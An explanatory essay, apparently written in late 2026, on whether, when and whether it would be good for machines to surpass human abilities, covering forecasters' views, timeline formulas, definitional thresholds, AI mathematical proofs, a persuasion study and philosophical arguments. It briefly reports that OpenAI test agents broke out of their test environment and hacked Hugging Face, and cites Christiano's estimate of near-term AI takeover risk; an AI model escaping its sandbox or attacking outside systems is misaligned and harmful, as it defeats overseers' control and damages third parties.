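# Will machines surpass human abilities? Whether, when, and whether to welcome it

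## Three questions: whether, when, and whether it is good

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago, and a cheap gadget now beats almost everyone at chess. Since the 1950s researchers have argued about whether machines will eventually pass people at the rest. The argument contains three questions, and people often answer one as though it settled the others. The question of direction is whether machines will ever exceed human abilities. The question of timing is when they will, if they do. The question of evaluation is whether that would be good or bad for people.

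Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both expect machines to match or surpass human abilities, but they disagree about when this will happen and whether it will be good. Both know the technology well, having shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Hinton told a New York audience in May 2026 that AI would probably get "much more intelligent than us", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, and he doubts that any human ability will stay out of its reach. LeCun sounds surer. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, including science.

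LeCun and Hinton give different dates, though Hinton's latest are not far from LeCun's earliest. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, LeCun said that machines would surpass people in all domains at some point, perhaps within the lifetime of some listeners and "possibly not in mine", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He was 65, so he seems to have decades in mind. He also thinks the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. Hinton expects this sooner. In May he guessed that AI would outdo the best mathematicians within ten years and close the gap with Einstein within about twenty. In November, on the American television show *Firing Line*, he gave three to ten years for AI to become smarter than people, as reported in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

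There is no such overlap on whether it would be good for machines to surpass us. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He is calm mainly because he expects people to stay in charge of machines cleverer than themselves, much as professors direct students cleverer than they are, rather than because he thinks such machines are a long way off. Hinton answers that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, a remark that Field (2026) quotes in *'Sock puppets'*. Neither argument depends on whether the machines arrive in 2030 or 2080.

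Hinton has also greatly changed his views on two separate questions, when superintelligence will arrive and whether it would be good. He told the same Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed that neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing.

People can be alarmed about AI without expecting disaster. Hinton's own figure of 10% to 20% implies that humanity is more likely than not to survive. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that this figure had no basis in science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not forecasting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). An evaluation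 therefore has at least two parts, how likely a bad outcome is and how large a chance of one a person will tolerate, and Huang and Hinton may differ on both.

### What today's AI systems are, and where they stand

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, by feeding it text and adjusting those numbers until it predicts the next word well. People then rate its answers, or a computer checks them if it can, as with programs and proofs, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The result is a trained model. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs, send messages and take a series of steps towards a goal. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and a benchmark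 is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing models. Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. As of December 2026, the abilities of these systems are very uneven. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, and LeCun maintains that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

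People read this record in opposite ways. Elon Musk, who has invested heavily in AI, said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while car companies have billions of hours of data and still no car that drives itself anywhere. Other users of the site objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange.

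Part of that quarrel is over definitions. Superintelligence usually means a machine much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Hinton used a looser definition, "smarter than people", when objecting to President Trump's proposal to rename AI "superintelligence", as Common Dreams reports in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a lower bar, a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. LeCun rejects that term because he considers human intelligence specialised, not general. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Someone who counts a famous proof as enough can say that the threshold has already been met, while someone who also requires a competent household robot can say that it is decades away, even if they agree on all the facts. A forecast date therefore means little unless the forecaster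 states the threshold.

### Direction and timing as two numbers

Suppose a forecaster has fixed on some definition of "machines surpass us". A simple formula then keeps direction and timing apart. Let q be the chance that it never happens. If it is the kind of thing that does happen, let h be the chance that it happens in any given year, provided it has not happened already. In that case the chance of getting through t years without it is (1 − h)^t, since each year has to pass quietly in turn, and the chance that it has happened by then is 1 − (1 − h)^t. Multiplying by 1 − q, the chance that it happens at all, gives

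P(t) = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − h)^t).

Here q is the forecaster's answer on direction and h is the answer on timing. The median date is the year P(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose two forecasters both put q at 0.1, so that each is 90% sure machines will eventually surpass people. Each forecaster's median is the t at which 0.9 × (1 − (1 − h)^t) = 0.5, which means (1 − h)^t = 4/9. If one has h = 0.02, a 2% chance each year, that takes about 40 years. If the other has h = 0.10, it takes about 8. Counting from the end of 2026, the first would say "around 2067" and the second "around 2034". In a newspaper they would look like a sceptic and a believer, though they give the same probability that it will ever happen.

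The median also obscures differences between forecasters, because it depends on both q and h. If q is raised to 0.4, the forecaster with h = 0.10 has a median 17 years away. That forecaster seriously doubts that machines will ever surpass human abilities, yet gives an earlier date than the patient forecaster, who has few doubts.

If q is 0.5 or more, there is no median date, because P(t) never rises above 1 − q. Someone who thinks machines will probably never surpass human abilities can still give a substantial chance of it happening soon. A forecaster with q = 0.6 and h = 0.20 thinks that current methods will probably fail for good, but that if they work, they will work quickly. This forecaster gives a 27% chance of it happening within five years, while the patient forecaster, who is 90% sure that it will happen eventually, gives 9%. The patient forecaster's probability takes about 29 years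 to catch up.

The two numbers start out separate, but evidence can link them. If t years pass without machines surpassing human abilities, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, changes the chance of "never" from q to q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − h)^t). After twenty such years, that chance rises from 10% to 48% for the forecaster who began with h = 0.10. It rises only to 14% for the one who began with h = 0.02, because that forecaster roughly expected twenty years without success. LeCun often points out that for seventy years each new approach to AI has led people to claim that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years. Those failed predictions count heavily against the people who made them, but much less against someone who always expected a long wait.

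The formula holds h constant, which cannot be right over long periods. A forecaster who adopted q = 0.1 and h = 0.10 in 1956 and never revised h would by now put "never" above 99%. In practice h depends on how far the technology has come, so a better formula would give each year its own h and multiply together the yearly probabilities that machines do not surpass humans. The formula also treats surpassing as an event, whereas LeCun expects continuous progress that no single test can capture. A forecaster can meet that objection by naming a threshold, though LeCun could fairly call the choice arbitrary.

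Judging whether the outcome would be good takes another number besides q and h, the chance that things go badly if machines do surpass people. Suppose the first two forecasters both set it at 15%, and any harm would come promptly. Over the next 30 years, the forecaster with h = 0.10 would put the risk of disaster at 13%, and the one with h = 0.02 would put it at 6%. They agree on how dangerous the machines would be and differ only on timing, so a headline figure such as Hinton's "10% to 20% within 30 years" depends partly on an assumption about timing.

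### Who holds which position

Real forecasters are harder to sort than imaginary ones because few of them answer all three questions in public. Hinton belongs with those who are alarmed and expect machines to surpass people early, meaning within about ten years. So does Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training models on people's ratings. Speaking alongside Hinton in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. His forecast is about a takeover rather than machines surpassing people at everything, and an AI system might not need to surpass people at everything to take over.

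Bengio, the third of the Turing laureates, doesn't name a year. He told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that the Hugging Face attack and other events had made him think things could go wrong sooner, and he wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems. He was already working on safety before those events, so his concern didn't begin with the shorter timeline. He also calls himself an optimist and thinks the world could end up much better because it faced the danger.

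The early and hopeful position has the weakest example. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. His company is trying to build it, which suggests that he expects good to come of it. But LeCun complains that Altman is among the executives who frighten the public by saying that AI could kill everyone, so "hopeful" fits Altman's conduct better than it fits all his statements. I have left out Musk because his remark about the Riemann proof gives a date but no clear view on whether the outcome would be good.

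Nobody in this section clearly holds the "late and alarmed" position or the "never" position. The first is consistent, since a forecaster with h = 0.02 can still think that the arrival will probably go badly. Several well-known objections sound like "never" but make a smaller claim. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* reports LeCun's remark that superintelligence will come "but not through LLMs", so he rejects one method but still expects superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models are not "beings" because they only predict what beings would say, and Pope Leo XIV has said that true comprehension comes from experience. Both claims are about what goes on inside a machine, and a machine could lack understanding in their sense and still outperform people at every task it is given.

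| Position | Person | Will it happen? | When? | Good or bad for people? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and hopeful | Sam Altman | Yes | Early versions perhaps a couple of years from February 2026 | Is building it, but also warns of the dangers | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East; Forlini |
| Early and alarmed | Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Three to ten years from November 2026 | 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | Amar Ujala; Lichtenberg |
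| Early and alarmed | Paul Christiano | Implied | High risk of takeover within three years of November 2026 | Bad unless control improves | Field |
| Early and alarmed | Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Sooner than he used to think; no year given | Dangerous on the present course, possibly very good on another | CBS News |
| Late and calm | Yann LeCun | Yes | Possibly after his own lifetime | Not worried "at all" about extinction | dig.watch; Forlini |
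| Late and alarmed | No clear example here | Yes | Decades away | Bad, or too risky | |
| Never | No clear example here; Marcus and Leo XIV make a narrower claim | No | No date | The question does not arise | |

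## Which abilities are distinctively human, and what it means to surpass them

Hinton, Altman and LeCun all expect machines to surpass people. Setting a threshold for this means choosing whom the machine must beat, whether the average person, a good professional, the best person alive or a well-equipped team. These are very different standards. Chess programs, for example, beat ordinary players decades before one beat the world champion in 1997.

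A machine can be better than people at a task without being able to do the whole job. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine completes the job without an error about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A person who makes more mistakes but notices and fixes them may well do the job better.

If surpassing people includes doing the work for less money, it can take years longer, since a machine may be able to do a lawyer's work long before it can do so for less than a lawyer charges. Some people also care how a machine gets its results, as well as whether they are right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes a model's behaviour from its internal representations and its mechanisms. A claim that a machine is "better than people" can be about its behaviour alone or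 also about its representations and mechanisms.

### Four thresholds that forecasters use

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

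*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the definition of AGI used in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts. The definition excludes physical work. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so workers who improve by using AI do not raise the standard.

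The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described AIs that are better than those experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The newer wording is a little stricter, because matching the experts is no longer enough, and it comes closer to describing whole jobs.

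| Threshold | Whom the machine must beat | On how much | Physical work | Cost | Results or process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "Human workers", level not stated | Every task | Included | Below human cost | Results |
| Full automation of labour | "Human workers", level not stated | Every occupation | Included | Below human cost | Results |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Up to five times human cost | Results |
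| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Left out in the earlier wording | Not stated | Results |

A system that beat a 90th-percentile professional at 92% of the tasks in every desk job, and sold for three times the cost of a person, would be AGI under LEAP's definition but would meet none of the others in the table. A system that outperformed the top experts at all mental work, at twenty times their salaries, would meet only the definition of TED-AI.

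HLMI and full automation of labour are harder to tell apart. An occupation is presumably a set of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave median dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. At least some of them must take the terms to mean something beyond their definitions.

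### Reasoning and mathematics

Philosophers since Aristotle have said that reason sets people apart. Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might do some things better than any of us, but that its failures at others would still reveal it to be a machine. He thought reason works in every situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action. The mathematical proofs of 2026 settle that machines can do some things better than any of us, but leave open whether they will still fail at others.

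The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result that needs no outside force. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

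The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the integral of 1/ln t up to x, by at most a constant times √x ln x.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, members of the Lean community confirmed that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorem is the one Riemann stated and that the proof rests on no unproven assumptions.

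Neither any single mathematician nor the profession as a whole had managed this in 167 years. The margin over human mathematicians may be smaller than that suggests, because Alessandro Maria Masullo released a draft proof of more than 900 pages on the same day, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. His former adviser Brian Conrad thinks it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), but thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready.

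Claude and Alpöge produced the proof together, which does not strictly fit HLMI because the definition requires unaided machines. OpenAI's agents come closer. The "more cheaply" condition barely applies, because paying people had never produced a proof.

If mathematicians want proofs in order to understand why something is true, much of the work remains. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, says no human yet fully understands the argument and finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits he doesn't understand all of it either, and Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, wrote its rules before AI and has not decided whether he qualifies.

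People also disagree about how far the skill extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis still struggles to plan a wedding. These views are closer than they sound, since no one can check a wedding plan automatically, as a proof checker checks a proof. Neither view has much to do with arguments from Gödel's theorem, which concern the limits of formal systems in general rather than any particular hard problem.

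### Language and originality

Descartes also proposed conversation as a test. He thought a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real people, according to Johnson, who writes for the University of California.

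The linguist Noam Chomsky instead distinguishes humans by how they learn language. He holds that children learn a grammar from little evidence because they are born with a "language organ". On this view, a language model only picks up patterns from vast data and cannot judge whether a language is possible for humans. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) replies with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that intelligence lies in doing things intelligently, not in a hidden organ behind the doing. This is a good reply if the question is who uses language well. It doesn't show that models learn as well as children, who are still far ahead because a model needs vastly more text than anyone hears in a lifetime. Learning from little evidence is itself an ability, and none of the four thresholds measures it directly.

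People have defended originality as distinctively human since 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Alpöge did not know how to order Claude to take the decisive steps of his proof. He singles out Claude's suggestion to chain together √X "theta lifts", a device from number theory, for a sum of length X, and he expects the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

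Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. People had toyed with these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together, he told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026). The full proof struck him at first glance as completely different. Much human originality is also recombination, so even the weaker result seems to go beyond what Lovelace thought machines could do.

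The arts offer less evidence. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Imitating an existing style would be weak evidence of originality, though many human songwriters would also fail a stricter test.

### Understanding people and moving them

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne listed social intelligence among the "engineering bottlenecks" that would keep computers out of many jobs. Persuasion is a part of social intelligence that researchers can measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI arguing for it. They compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted about something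 neutral.

The study's human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3, while the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individuals, and none exceeded the AI's average.

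They then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, the gap shrank to 4.1 points. With no limits on length or speed, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it was held to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation, true or false, predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between the groups.

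The AI won by supplying more claims. I would still count the win, because no campaign would slow its AI down to make the contest fair. But winning that way may not require knowing much about the person being persuaded, so the study is much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it understands them.

A further experiment tested behaviour. Eighteen professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The effects of persuasion mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. All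 the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might still do better.

### Practical judgement

Aristotle observed that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom about particular situations takes experience. The same is roughly true of current AI. Most practical judgement is hard to score, but forecasting is an exception because we eventually learn whether a forecast was right.

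The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. These are mostly specialised systems, and general models are about six months behind. AI forecasters are also much cheaper than a team of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. On this task, machines nearly meet even the strict wording of HLMI.

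This task is narrow, however. Policymakers want to know what would happen if they chose one option over another. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions, and the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still below the top superforecasters. Nobody yet knows how well AI forecasts decades ahead. Both people and machines have also misjudged AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve, before the end of the year, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann.

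### Skilled movement and Moravec's paradox

Few philosophers called walking or folding a shirt distinctively human, since animals move very well. Engineers learned how hard movement is when they tried to build machines that could do it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution refined our ancestors' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we see and move without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

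The 2023 survey suggests that AI researchers had not absorbed the lesson. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, and to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. AI solved a long-standing problem within three years, while electricians still wire houses.

Another explanation attributes the difference to data and checking. A system can attempt a proof millions of times, and a computer checks each attempt. A robot practises in real time, every house is different, and its mistakes can start a fire. If engineers must rediscover a skill that evolution developed slowly, robots may lag for a long time. But if robots mostly lack practice, good simulations or a large fleet of working robots could close the gap quickly. LeCun's comparison with the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is consistent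 with both explanations.

Only some thresholds depend on robots. LEAP's AGI could arrive before any machine can do a plumber's work, but HLMI could not. HLMI also depends on cost, so a machine that wired a house perfectly for ten times an electrician's fee would not count towards it.

### Consciousness and moral responsibility

Some people would say that all of this overlooks what makes us distinctive, that we experience things and are responsible for what we do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who replies to Chinese messages by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of them. He argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand the messages either, however good its replies are.

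Nobody has a measurement that would settle whether a model has an inner life. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls a model's reports about itself weak evidence. A model trained on what people write about their inner lives would produce similar reports whether or not it had one.

It is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to surpass people in consciousness or responsibility. We don't rank one another by how conscious we are, and responsibility is partly a standing that other people grant, as the survey's exception for jurors reflects. A machine could therefore pass all four thresholds without being conscious or responsible, which might matter greatly to whether its arrival was good.

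### The AI effect

People tend to think less of an ability once a machine has it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. A remark usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the standard example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 did not have general intelligence and could not talk about poetry.

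People who downgraded chess after that had learned that fast search can substitute for whatever grandmasters do, so their revision was fair. It would have been unfair if they had learned nothing new about how the machine worked, or if they had held it to a standard they would never apply to a person.

That test gives different results for different 2026 cases. Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the result most often named in advance as a warning sign, so anyone who named it and is now unconcerned should explain why. One explanation is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. This is a decent explanation because it predicts where AI should stay weak and could turn out false.

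Dismissing the persuasion result because the AI used more facts looks like changing the test after the AI has passed it, since we admire human debaters for marshalling facts. Forecasters who ask for conditional predictions wanted them all along and had settled for the easier kind. People who point to household robots are also applying an old test, since Moravec set that challenge in 1988.

### Whether machines have already reached human-level intelligence

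In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. In their view, this doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either, and a machine need not work the way a brain does. They say we judge other people's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

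They then sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They credited the models with the first two. The Riemann proof has since become a serious candidate for the third.

According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether AGI existed, meaning a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% said it did.

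Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were less impressed. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his colleagues shift their definition. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics point out that some human cognitive tasks involve a body. Story seems right to me, and they could fix this by explicitly excluding physical skill, as LEAP does, and making a narrower claim. Will Conner wanted a better answer to the idea that general intelligence includes forming new goals. Chen and his colleagues had replied only that an oracle that speaks when consulted can still be intelligent.

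Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, would give all the right answers with no intelligence, so the right answers cannot be enough. Such a table could never exist, because 27 characters allow 27^300, or about 10^429, messages of 300 characters, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that and says his point is conceptual. He is right about that, but the argument shows little about a machine that has to fit in a data centre and so must work out most of its answers, including any proof that nobody had written before.

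Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, objects that only the human mind is a black box. He argues that engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next word, which explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for. This test is too strict, because everything a physical system does has a physical mechanism behind it, and people would fail the same test once neuroscience was complete. The test would also make the AI effect permanent. Vannacci overstates what engineers know, too, since they understand the training procedure much better than what the network has learned from it. Bergen says of his own field that "we do not understand why we were successful".

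I find the objection about breadth more persuasive. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that benchmark scores have risen but denies that this shows general intelligence, because the tests do not cover everything general intelligence requires. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that recent audits of the tests' methods seriously undermine the inference from scores to general ability. That counts against the expert tier, which relies on exam-like results. A new proof is not an exam result, but it is evidence about only one field. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a 2023 framework, "Levels of AGI", that separates depth in a task from breadth across tasks. The proofs show great depth, but how much breadth accompanies it is still disputed.

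Even if Chen and his colleagues are right, that would not show that machines have passed any of the four thresholds. Chen and his colleagues compare a machine with an individual, and no individual could pass any of the four, since nobody outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, let alone every worker at every task. The thresholds require a machine to beat all the specialists at once, which is a good deal more than human-level intelligence.

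## The argument that machines will eventually surpass us

By most accounts machines have not yet met any of the four thresholds that forecasters use, so anyone who expects them to do so needs an argument about the future. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Human abilities come from a physical system.
2. People can build a machine that achieves whatever that system achieves.
3. Human ability is not the upper limit for such machines.
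4. People will go on building better machines until some of them surpass us.

If all four premises are true, so is the conclusion. No premise includes a date, so the argument leaves open when machines will surpass us. Without the words "until some of them surpass us", the argument would fail, because machines could improve every year and still level off below human ability. Someone who gives each premise a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion at least an 81% chance (0.95^4) and "never" at most 19%.

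### The brain as a physical system

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other rule-following machine given the right instructions. Digital computers are practical versions of it. Turing (1951) argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, that if any machine can fairly be described as a brain, then so can any digital computer, since a computer with enough memory and speed could imitate that machine. The argument works only if someone could in principle calculate what the brain will do, and Turing mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had thought quantum mechanics ruled this out. Chance in the brain would not be much of an obstacle, because engineers can build chance into a machine too, but a process that followed no physical law would be a much bigger one.

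In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that machines could reach human-level intelligence. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and the brain is an organ. If engineers can simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's approximate behaviour, they will have built human-level intelligence. Someone could object, as Descartes held, that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a nonphysical process that moves the body in ways no machine could copy, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

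A weaker form of dualism holds that consciousness is nonphysical but has no effect on what people do. That view doesn't help the objector, because the thresholds measure only results.

### From a physical brain to a built one

Some physical things, such as the Sun, are beyond anyone's power to build, so the premise that people can build something to match the brain needs its own evidence. Its defenders usually point to evolution. They argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it too, and faster. Moravec compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

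Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. The inhabitants of those rare planets would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. Our existence therefore cannot by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

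Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, and the strength of the evolutionary argument depends on who is right. Some accept the self-indication assumption, which tells you to favour theories on which more observers exist. Far more observers would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so this rule strongly supports the argument, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Others accept the self-sampling assumption, which tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Under this rule, the strength of the argument depends on the details of evolutionary history.

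One such detail is timing. Suppose evolution had to complete n hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that succeed, the chance of finishing by time t in a habitable period of length T is (t/T)^n. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, people appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, which matches the economist Robin Hanson's calculation. With a hundred steps, it would be about one in five billion. Human evolution may therefore have depended on a few very unlikely steps, but hardly on hundreds.

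A second clue is that crows, elephants and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. In slides on the problem, Shulman lists three possibilities this leaves open: human-level intelligence may evolve easily from such a start, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be the hard one, or the ancestor's nervous system may have been an unusually lucky starting point. The timing model suggests that our line has taken at most one hard step in the six million years since it split from the chimpanzee line. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it.

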